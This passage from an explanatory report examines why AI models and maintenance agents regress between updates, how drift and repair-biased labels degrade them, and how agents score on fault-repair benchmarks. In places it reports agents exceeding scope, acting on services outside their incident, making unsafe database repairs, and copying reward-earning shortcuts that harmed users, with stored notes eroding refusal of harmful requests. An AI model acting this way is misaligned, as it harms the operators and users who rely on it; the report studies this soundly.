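| Codex 5.5 | 23.6% |
| Claude 4.6 | 27.1% |
| Claude 4.7 | 16.1% |

The newest version in each family did best. But Codex 5.4 broke existing tests more often than Codex 5.3, even though it completed more of the assigned tasks. An operator choosing between them on task completion alone would have picked the version that did more damage to working code.

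The damage can build up over a series of changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a chain of requests on the same program, and the agents had no memory of the earlier conversations. Regressions were the most common type of first failure for every model tested, accounting for 37% to 55% of first failures. In most regressions, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request.

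### Suppliers change models without notice

An operator that uses a hosted model may not know when the model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that a supplier can change a model's weights, safety rules or serving software without changing the address customers use. It cites Chen and colleagues, who found that the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Extra formatting around good code would count as a failure on this measure, and it would also break an automated system that ran the code without checking it.

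*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes more widely. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and these probabilities can shift even when the model's text looks the same. The researchers checked 189 hosted model services from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They counted only shifts that were large and far outside a service's normal variation, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They had no complete record of real changes to compare with, and a shift in probabilities doesn't mean the answers got worse.

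Some suppliers don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore uses prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model will alter how often each answer appears. In tests, this cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that relied only on the model's text. An operator could run this check every day and repeat its full tests whenever the results shifted.

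Unannounced changes also weaken safety paperwork. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. A contract that requires advance notice or a fixed model version would help with deliberate updates, but not with changes the supplier made by accident.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how faults in the company's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

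From 5 August, the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's platform, which offered the same model, the share peaked at 0.18%.

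On 25 August, a wrong setting on some of the company's servers began causing Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers and obvious mistakes in computer code.

The remaining fault had been hidden for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a fault in a different operation, which quickly finds the most likely words. That operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain settings, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. As with the faulty fixes in the previous section, a reasonable repair had made the system less reliable.

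Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, checks some outputs by hand and releases changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks did not reveal the problem sooner:

- Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its test scores barely changed.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen bad answers.
- The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.
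- The test results were too noisy, and engineers did not immediately connect a rise in complaints with the routine traffic change.

The routing fault would have been hard to detect at first, as a rough calculation shows. If it affected 0.8% of test questions and spoiled half of those answers, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. But the score of a model that gets about 80% on a 1,000-question test can easily vary by more than 1 point by chance. It would take about 40,000 questions for a 0.4-point drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the test would detect the fault only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests.

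Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), marked it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive tests and would start running quality tests continuously on the live service. A maintenance agent that used one of the affected models could have given worse diagnoses during those weeks even if its operator had changed nothing.

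### Regression suites

A regression suite is a saved set of cases with known answers that engineers run on each new version. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that customers run their own tests and automatically block any update that fails until someone has reviewed it. This also works for hosted models if the operator can choose when to switch versions.

Test suites are good at finding common regressions. If an update breaks 2% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 of them. But if it breaks only one case in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that the sample will contain none. Operators should therefore deliberately add test cases for rare and dangerous failures.

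Most of the effort goes into establishing the right answers, which may require inspections, and keeping them current as equipment changes. Engineers can also fit a prompt to the tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) deals with this by hiding tests of the old behaviour from the program that rewrites the prompt, then using them to score the result.

A rule against any regression would block almost every model update. It makes more sense to forbid new errors in a short list of critical cases and limit them elsewhere.

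### Training penalties for new errors

Developers can also train a model to avoid regressions. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases that the old version got right

The loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and *λ* controls how much weight new errors receive. Yan and colleagues found that this kind of penalty helped only a little in their image tests. They got better results by training the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. For two copies of the same network, this reduced regressions from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the new network was larger and more accurate, a similar method reduced regressions from 4.89% to 2.90% but lost about a tenth of the accuracy gain.

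Averaging the outputs of 16 networks reduced regressions further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as much computing. None of the methods helped much when the new model had to learn 500 extra categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is part of the continuing research.

Developers can apply the same idea to agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), an attempt that broke any test the program had previously passed earned no reward, however many new requirements it met. This rule protects only behaviour that the tests cover. It also must be applied during training, so an operator that buys its model can only ask the supplier to use it.

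### Running old and new versions side by side

An operator can run the new version on live data while the old version stays in control. In the earlier example, the two versions disagree on 500 of 10,000 inspections. If each answer is either "sound" or "failing", checking only those 500 cases will reveal all 200 regressions.

This takes extra computing and staff time, and the supplier has to keep the old version available. It misses the 200 cases that both versions get wrong, as well as any type of failure that doesn't occur during the trial. It also gives limited evidence about an agent that carries out repairs, because the operator never sees what the new version's actions would have done. A staged rollout can show some of those effects by giving the new version control of a few sites first.

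Some operators might prefer to keep both versions permanently and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this on language models by returning 10% of questions to the older version. This also lost some of the new version's corrections, so only one of the three examples they describe in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. It was also hard to choose which questions to send back. On one benchmark, the new version's confidence predicted regressions well among questions the old version had answered correctly. Without that information, which an operator wouldn't have in advance, it was only slightly better than chance.

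Keeping the old version also lets the operator roll back, but a rollback can cause regressions too. In tests by Yu and colleagues, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 made 21.8% of judgements newly wrong, about three times as many as the original update. If staff have spent months learning to work with the new version, the operator should tell them before switching back where the old one is weaker.

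## Why does a system get worse between updates?

A model can lose accuracy between updates because the equipment it monitors keeps changing. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in the equipment, its use or its sensors that makes the model's training data less representative. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, but repairs distort those records, so retraining can also make the model worse.

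### How drift affects a pump

The pumps in the earlier examples vibrate at an average of 4 millimetres a second when healthy and 6 when failing, with a standard deviation of 1. The model issues a warning at any reading above 5. The table shows how its errors change if the model stays the same while something else changes.

| Change | Sound pumps wrongly flagged | Failing pumps missed |
|---|---|---|
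| None | 16% | 16% |
| New sensors read 0.5 too high | 31% | 7% |
| A heavier load adds 1 to every reading | 50% | 2% |
| A new bearing material alters the wear pattern, so failing pumps average only 5 | 16% | 50% |

New sensors or a heavier load would cause many false alarms, which staff would soon notice. The new wear pattern triples the number of missed failures but doesn't change the number of false alarms, so staff see nothing wrong until pumps start to break.

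The repairs also differ. Engineers can subtract 0.5 from the new sensors' readings. To account for load, they can give the model a load measurement so that it can tell a heavily loaded pump from a failing one. With the new wear pattern, no threshold reliably separates sound pumps from failing ones. Even the best one, 4.5, wrongly flags 31% of sound pumps and misses 31% of failing ones. The operator needs examples of the new kind of failure, and perhaps a different sensor.

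Researchers describe these changes with two probabilities. P(*x*) is how often the model receives a reading *x*, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance of an outcome *y*, such as a failure, given that reading. If only P(*x*) changes, the model receives a different mix of readings, but what it learned in training still applies. If P(*y*|*x*) changes, the correct prediction for the same reading changes too. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) calls this concept drift.

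The same event can be either kind, depending on which inputs the model receives. A heavier load changes only the mix of inputs if the model receives both load and vibration, but it changes what a vibration reading of 5 means if the model receives vibration alone.

Drift can be sudden, as when a new sensor is installed, or gradual, as when equipment wears. Gradual drift is easy to overlook because wear is normal. *BALLAST* (2026), a simulation study of industrial control systems, cites maintenance guidance that treats a pump's slow loss of efficiency as an expected condition rather than a fault, so maintenance staff may have no reason to mention it to the people who maintain the model.

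### Measured decline in industrial models

Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, studied a 660-megawatt coal-fired power plant. They trained a neural network on January data to predict the pressure drop across an air preheater, which uses exhaust heat to warm incoming air. The model explained 98% of the variation in its test data. Between 7 and 10 April, its average daily error exceeded twice the test error three times in a row, the team's threshold for updating the model. By then, both the inputs and the correlations between them had shifted. Updating the model reduced the error to between 1.0 and 1.8 times its original level, depending on the method and the amount of data.

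The researchers replayed recorded data rather than running the model live. They also switched from 10-minute to 8-minute averages between January and April, which may explain part of the decline. Drift can be much faster. *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality* describes a model for predicting product weight whose error more than doubled within 300 mouldings.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both kinds of drift at a water-treatment test plant. The model is designed to detect cyberattacks rather than worn parts, but like many maintenance models, it learns normal readings and flags departures from them. Trained on 2015 data, it detected 20 of 41 staged attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On normal data from 2017, the false-alarm rate rose to about 1%, or three to four false alarms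 an hour.

Resetting the alarm threshold with 2017 data kept false alarms low in 2019, but the model no longer detected attacks reliably. As with the new wear pattern in the pumps, the false-alarm rate did not reveal the loss of detection. The 2019 tests of the physical sensors included only 11 attacks, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Drift can also make equipment look better than it is. Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, used data from the manufacturer Vestas to look for wind turbines that were slowly losing output. Of 35 turbines, 24 declined, four showed no significant change and seven seemed to improve. Recalibrated sensors appear to explain some of the improvement. The data had no event logs, so the researchers couldn't look up when each sensor had changed. Operators can avoid this problem with little effort by logging sensor changes,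 part replacements and software updates.

Not every model gets steadily less accurate without updates. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) tested a model that forecasts demand for processing power and memory on servers at the bank ING, using 16 series of measurements from about nine months of 2023. Without updates, accuracy got steadily worse on some series but not on most. An operator therefore has to measure drift in its own equipment, because it can't safely infer from the coal plant or the bank how long its model will stay accurate.

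### Repairs hide whether a warning was right

When a model issues a warning about a pump and a crew replaces the bearing, nobody finds out whether the old bearing would have failed. The record shows a warning, a repair and a working pump whether the warning was correct or a false alarm.

This matters when the operator retrains the model, because someone has to decide how to label the repaired assets. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 assets, the model caught 9 of the month's 10 failures and raised 100 false alarms. If crews repaired all 109 flagged assets, each way of labelling them would damage the training data in a different way.

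| Label for repaired assets | Real failures labelled as failures | Sound assets labelled as failures | Real failures labelled as sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Sound | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Left out of the data | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When operators label flagged servers as failures, retraining teaches the model to repeat its false alarms. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where models predict which servers will fail so that software can move customers' work elsewhere. Even with weekly retraining, the models' average F1 score fell from 78% in the first week of predictions to 57% in the fourth. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are right.

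The team also ran a test in which it could see the true outcomes, and models retrained on them scored 72% in the final week. The two experiments may not have used identical training data, but the gap between their results suggests that bad labels did more harm than drift.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates a similar process with hospital, income and credit data. In the hospital example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, which makes the prediction look right. Labelling a repair prompted by a false alarm as a pump failure has the same effect on the data, even though the alarm doesn't normally make the pump fail.

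The simulation assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm was recorded as correct. With repeated updates, the model got worse at predicting real outcomes, though it could seem to improve when judged against the corrupted records. A warning threshold that gave fewer false alarms reduced the damage. Frequent updates did more harm when each one discarded old data than when the original, clean records stayed in the training set. A silent trial, in which staff never see the model's predictions, would not reveal this problem because the predictions couldn't influence the records.

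**Labelling flagged assets as sound** can make the model unlearn a true signal. In the example fleet, the records would show no failures among the 109 flagged assets and one among the other 9,891. A retrained model could therefore treat the warning signs as harmless. Failures would then return, and the model would relearn the signal at the next retraining. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that repeated updates of this general kind can end in a steady oscillation between two predictions, or settle at a point where the model predicts its own effect.

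Evidence from a live system suggests a milder effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied software that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and simulated retraining. Each retraining reduced AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated. The simulation that best matched the hospital assumed that about 10% of alerts saved a patient. The loss could be larger in maintenance, because a crew that replaces every flagged bearing prevents nearly all the failures the model predicts.

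Repairs made in response to one model's predictions can also spoil another model's data. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a hospital simulation in which acting on predictions often undermined the assumptions behind the models.

Leaving repaired machines out of the training data avoids false labels but discards most of the failures a good model finds. Li and colleagues tested this on disk records from the storage company Backblaze, replaying them as if repairs had hidden the outcomes. In the last period, an average of only 19% of the failures remained in the training data across the four types of model they tried.

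| Training data | Warnings that were right | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 75% | 71% |
| Flagged disks left out | 82% | 44% |
| Flagged disks counted as part failure, part sound | 60% | 80% |

The last row is the team's own method, which Azure now uses. If about 70% of a model's warnings were right in its first validation, the method counts each later warning as 70% of a failure and 30% of a sound disk. This works best when the percentage is still roughly correct, but drift can make it outdated.

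In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, by contrast, leaving out the flagged cases worked best. Their model wrongly flagged 20% of negative cases, so keeping those labels would have made it much worse. An operator should compare the methods on its own past data before choosing one.

### Scheduled replacement biases records too

Replacing parts on a fixed schedule hides outcomes in a simpler way. Suppose equal numbers of a part would last two, four, six and eight years, but the operator replaces every part after five. The failure records then contain only the parts that lasted two and four years, so the average recorded life is three years when the true average is five. According to *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026), this bias leads operators to replace machines too often.

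The paper accounts for scheduled replacements with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that counts each part replaced at five years as having lasted at least that long. This works because the schedule doesn't depend on each part's condition. A crew acting on warnings removes the parts that look worst, so treating those parts as if they had been replaced on schedule would make the equipment seem more durable than it is.

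### Agents that learn from their own results

A maintenance agent that stores notes can mislead itself in a similar way. In the earlier payment example, an agent that checked too soon after a restart would note that restarting works, repeat the restart and the early check next time, and record another success.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents copy shortcuts like this, using 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had earned good ratings before but harmed the user or the business. For example, a customer-service agent might learn to offer refunds nobody had asked for.

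Notes from ordinary work also affected an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. The share of harmful requests it refused in a separate safety test fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

These were laboratory tests of safety and judgement, so they don't show that agents get worse at repairs. Notes helped OpsAgent, but it kept only notes from correct diagnoses, which requires someone who knows the right answer. A maintenance agent could do the same by saving a repair as a success only after an engineer confirms the cause.

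### Why operators notice late

Suppose a model used to catch 90% of failures and now catches 70%. The number of failures an operator must observe to detect the change is approximately

*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

where *p*₀ is the old share and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With *p*₀ = 0.9 and *p*₁ = 0.7, *n* is about 24.

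Collecting 24 failures takes over two months at ten failures a month, and two years at one a month. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 316 failures, or more than two and a half years at ten a month. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, 2022) describes a public dataset on metro train compressors that contains three catastrophic failures in total.

The real delay may be longer, because the calculation assumes that the operator can count the failures the model caught. The operator can count the missed failures, since those assets break. But if crews repair every flagged asset, the operator can't easily tell which ones would have failed and which were false alarms.

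### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to inspect the parts that crews remove. A cracked bearing suggests that the warning was right, and an undamaged one suggests a false alarm. Inspection can't always show whether a warning was right, because a worn bearing might have lasted another week or another year. Inspectors who know about the warning may also look harder for damage, so they should examine some parts without knowing which ones the model flagged. Inspecting parts from scheduled replacements too would reveal some damage that the model missed.

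When software fails, there is no broken part to examine. Moving work off a suspect server changes the conditions that might have made it fail, and restarting a program erases its memory. Operators can preserve some of the evidence by saving the logs and a copy of the memory before doing either.

Operators can also ignore a random sample of low-risk warnings and see whether the assets fail. If they ignore one in ten, each result can stand for ten similar warnings in the training data. In the example fleet, about 11 assets a month would go untouched, and about one of them would fail. The operator would pay for that failure and still learn slowly. This approach suits only equipment whose failure is cheap and harmless, such as a pump with a working spare, so the results may not apply to critical equipment.

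Monitoring the inputs is much faster because operators don't have to wait for failures. If new sensors read 0.5 too high, the average of 100 independent readings will show the shift clearly. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) recommends such detectors for failure prediction when true outcomes are too expensive to collect continuously.

Input monitoring is poor at detecting a change in what a reading means. If one pump in 1,000 is failing and the new wear pattern lowers its vibration from 6 to 5, the fleet's average falls by only 0.001. Input monitoring can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect accuracy. The detector that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used at ING did not use forecast errors and had trouble with gaps in the data. In most cases, retraining only when it detected a change was about as accurate as retraining every month, but monthly retraining was better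 where the data changed quickly.

An input alarm shouldn't trigger retraining automatically. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of AI in water filtration and similar processes, warns that continuous retraining can carry sensor errors into the model. If a pump's sensor is faulty, a model retrained on its readings will learn to treat them as normal, so engineers should check the sensor before retraining.

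## How often do AI agents repair faults correctly?

In tests published in 2026, researchers put faults into running computer systems and had AI agents try to repair them. The best repair rates ranged from about 2% to 79%, mainly because the tasks differed. In one test, agents had half an hour to solve a single problem, while in another they faced about sixty overlapping faults and had less than two minutes per turn.

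Most of this evidence comes from software. In the main test for industrial equipment, agents answer questions about the equipment but don't repair it.

### One problem at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems, each in a working online service with simulated customers. The agents could read logs and measurements and run commands that changed the system. For each problem, they submitted a written diagnosis and then attempted a repair.

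A language model judged each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. A program judged each repair by checking whether the fault was gone and the service was healthy. Each agent tried every problem three times, with a 30-minute limit. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Stratus is a research agent designed for this work.

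| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

One agent had the highest diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and another had the highest repair rate, 78.5%. The agent that most often both diagnosed and repaired the fault did so in 60.7% of runs.

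Agents often repaired a fault after misdiagnosing it. This happened in about 24% of Stratus's runs with Sonnet 4.6, or 30% of its successful repairs. Sometimes the agent recognized a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy. In other runs it saw that the failure persisted and kept trying new explanations until something worked. These repairs help the service, but an agent that saved its first diagnosis as a note would store a wrong explanation alongside a repair that worked.

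The opposite also happened. Depending on the agent, between 11% and 32% of correct diagnoses led to a failed repair.

The table shows results from a system without background disturbances. When the researchers added brief, harmless ones, such as an unrelated program that crashed and restarted by itself, Claude Code's rate for getting both parts right fell from 60.7% to 53.7%, and Stratus's fell from 54.8% to 39.6% with the same model. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance they were investigating.

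Agents also did much worse on 13 problems involving types of failure that older benchmarks lacked. Claude Code solved 61% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28% of the new ones, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64% to 18%. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk.

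Other new problems involved self-sustaining overloads. In one, a program gave up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. A brief slowdown made requests time out, and the retries then kept the system overloaded after the slowdown ended. Agents usually found the faulty retry settings, but none identified both interacting causes in any problem of this kind.

The size of the drop is uncertain because each agent had only 39 runs. Claude Code solved more of these 13 problems with the disturbances (49%) than without them (28%), probably by chance. The drop still matters because engineers remove frequent faults first, so the failures left in a mature system may resemble these 13 problems more than the other 77.

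### Sixty faults in an hour

Operations staff rarely face one fault at a time with a clear start. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of an online service for a nominal 90 minutes. The test software introduced about sixty faults in the first hour, at a rate that rose fourfold. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11.

Some faults were direct interference, such as cutting off a program's network connection. Others were ordinary-looking changes to code or settings. One change added a price check that read only the whole-number part of each price, so it rejected everything that cost less than a dollar. Each code change had passed the service's own automated tests, as a real regression might.

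The agent received only a growing list of alerts, many of which could have come from more than one fault. Every two minutes, it had up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. The test software removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes.

The score is based on three steps. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent correctly grouped the fault's alerts into an incident, *b* is 1 if it identified the responsible service and the defective part, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each value is otherwise 0.

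score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

The value of *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, which halves the score. None did.

An agent can score fairly well without repairing any faults. For example, it would score 40 if it grouped the alerts for 45 of 60 faults and located 27 of those faults. The agent with the best score, 41.3, had much the same pattern. It grouped the alerts for 77.5% of faults, located 49.1% and repaired 1.7%, using fixed rules to group alerts and one call to a language model per turn.

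No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults. The method that reached 2.4% used no AI. It looked up each alert in a fixed table and then restarted a program, rolled it back or added capacity. It also had the second-highest score, 33.5. The best AI agents repaired 2.3%, a negligible difference, so they did no better at repairs than a simple set of rules.

### When doing nothing would have been better

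Tian and colleagues also counted the customer requests that failed or were slow, and compared each total with the total from a run in which nobody intervened. They tested 19 combinations of method and model, averaging each over three applications. In seven of the 19, more requests failed or were slow than when nobody intervened. The worst combination increased the number by about 50%, and the best reduced it by 23%.

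Small differences from the do-nothing run may be chance. One agent, ORBIT, has no figure for the share of its actions that were risky, which implies that it never changed the system, yet its totals were 1% and 7% below the do-nothing run. Two of the seven bad results differed by similarly small amounts, at 1% and 3% above that run. The other five were 11% to 50% above it, and one of those came from the fixed table without AI.

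The remaining four were AI agents running on Kimi K2.5. With the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four agents left customers better off than doing nothing would have. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent is safe with one model because it was safe with another.

A repair can cause harm even when the diagnosis is right, because restarting a program or rolling it back can interrupt service to customers. One general-purpose agent also affected services outside the incident it was trying to fix, in 22% of its actions with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

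The test was deliberately severe, and the researchers used two inexpensive models on a budget of less than $8 per run. The 2.4% also partly reflects speed, because time was very short. Among the methods that repaired anything, the median repair took 7 to 13 minutes, about as long as the faults lasted. In one run, Claude Code identified the service running a bad software version, but then tried two useless settings changes and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late to count.

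Agents did better with fewer faults. One agent completed all three steps for 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs also used different equipment, timing and faults, so the number of faults may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Correct diagnosis, invalid repair

AI agents can identify a fault correctly and still propose a repair that doesn't work. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop. With the strongest set-up, the five language models identified the faulty service in 91% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 37% to 60%. Even when the models correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid.

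For example, one program may be unable to look up another's network address. A model may identify this problem but still propose restarting the program, which doesn't fix the lookup.

The averages combine very good results on some types of fault with very bad results on others. All five models proposed valid repairs for at least 92% of overloaded processors, network delays and crashed programs, but none proposed a valid repair for any of the 96 address-lookup incidents. Without those incidents, the best model's rate would rise from 60% to about 88%.

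About 30% of invalid plans named a plausible operation but didn't meet the rules for a complete plan. Plans for address-lookup faults often omitted the connection to be repaired. An incomplete plan still fails, but it is less dangerous than a complete plan to repair the wrong thing, because software can reject it before anything changes.

The researchers also ran one model's plans on a live system. The plans restored the service in 146 of 302 cases, but a case counted only if its plan was already on the list of valid repairs, so the trial can't show whether any of the "invalid" plans would have worked.

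Qi and colleagues compared language models with a simple table that lists one standard action for each type of fault. When they used the table with the correct diagnosis for every incident, the listed action was valid 59.9% of the time. When the best language model diagnosed a fault correctly, its action was valid 60.5% of the time, so it was about as good as the table at choosing a repair.

*From Outcomes to Components* (2026), which tested models' proposed repairs to corrupted data, also found that the ability to recognise a fault did not always match the ability to recover from it. Some repairs made matters worse, so the paper's recovery scale includes negative values.

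### A comparison with human experts

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human database administrators in 106 scenarios built around running PostgreSQL databases, a widely used type. It counted a repair as safe only if the database recovered without any violation of the test's safety constraints. The human reference safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

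The humans passed nearly every scenario, so impossible tasks can't explain the agents' low scores. Chance can't explain them either. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) notes that each system tried each scenario only once, but with 106 scenarios, the 17.9% figure is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

Together, the eight automated systems diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% of runs and fixed it in 19.6%, but repaired it safely in only 12.4%. More than a third of the fixes were therefore unsafe, and an operator that checked only whether the database was working again would have counted these as good repairs. The safe repair rate was 19.6% on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones.

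Newer models may do better. *DiagDBench* (2026) tests eight database agents on 454 problems. One agent uses GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model. Each agent can take at most 20 actions per problem and must submit a diagnostic report and the code for a repair. The scores can't be compared directly with a safe repair rate because the task is too different.

### Results from live service

Published results from live systems mostly concern diagnosis. *GaussMaster* (2025) describes an assistant for the GaussDB database and reports that, in use at banks, it selected and ran diagnostic tools with more than 95% accuracy. The assistant follows decision trees that experts wrote, which probably makes the task easier. OpsAgent's 84% at Lenovo was also a diagnosis rate, and Deutsche Telekom reported more than 100 automatic actions but not how many failed. None of these figures shows what share of an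 agent's repairs worked.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how Claude Code handled eight real database incidents in a messaging system at a large technology company. Limited access to live data held the agent back in all eight. In four of them it also reasoned wrongly, and only evidence from the live system that the agent couldn't obtain itself revealed the mistake. Testing each wrong guess meant releasing another version of the software.

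Test environments usually give agents much more access than a utility with strict security rules would allow, so the same agent might get worse results there. An operator can let the agent read live data without letting it change settings, which would help with diagnosis and carries less risk than allowing changes.

### Questions about chillers and air handlers

The best-known benchmark for physical equipment is IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. Agents work in a simulated environment with 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. They retrieve data, forecast readings, explain faults and recommend maintenance, and a language model grades the answers.

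Some tasks test whether the agent declines to answer when it should. One is to predict how much energy a chiller will use in a particular week. The chiller's recorded power was zero for days because it wasn't running, so the correct response is that the data can't support a forecast.

According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 tasks, or about 65%, and the best model on the published leaderboard, GPT-4.1, did about the same. Most of the failures were in tasks that required counting across many documents, combining several sources or working out how pieces of equipment were connected. Both models are now old, so 65% is a poor guide to what current models can do.

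IBM also reports more than 90% correct results on 42 scenarios from a live deployment. A domain expert checked them, but the figure is the supplier's own and the scenarios are not public.

Such tests are rare, partly because the data are scarce. Patel and colleagues reviewed 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other operational context. Without records of what the crew did and whether it helped, researchers can test whether a model detects a fault but not whether it would choose the right repair.

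### Do agents give the same result twice?

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by giving an agent the same task several times. If it succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and its overall consistency is the average across tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

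Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of repairing any fault, while another always repairs eight of ten equally common types of fault and never repairs the other two. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 0.36 and the second has a consistency of 1. The operator could let the second agent handle the eight types it repairs and send the other two to engineers. With the first agent, any repair might fail, and if a fault came back five times, the agent would have a 33% chance of repairing it every time.

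The Princeton University researchers tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little. Their reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well an agent keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.

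An agent's consistency score can fall even when the agent improves. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, while a better version that succeeds half the time scores 0. Some of the lag could therefore come from agents that have begun to succeed at tasks they used to fail. Such an agent is still hard for an operator to use without supervision, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

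Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the combined score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. Operators should likewise count harmful actions separately from repair rates.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the agent faced | What counted as success | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|---|
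| Clark and colleagues | One problem, 30 minutes | Correct diagnosis and working repair | 60.7% |
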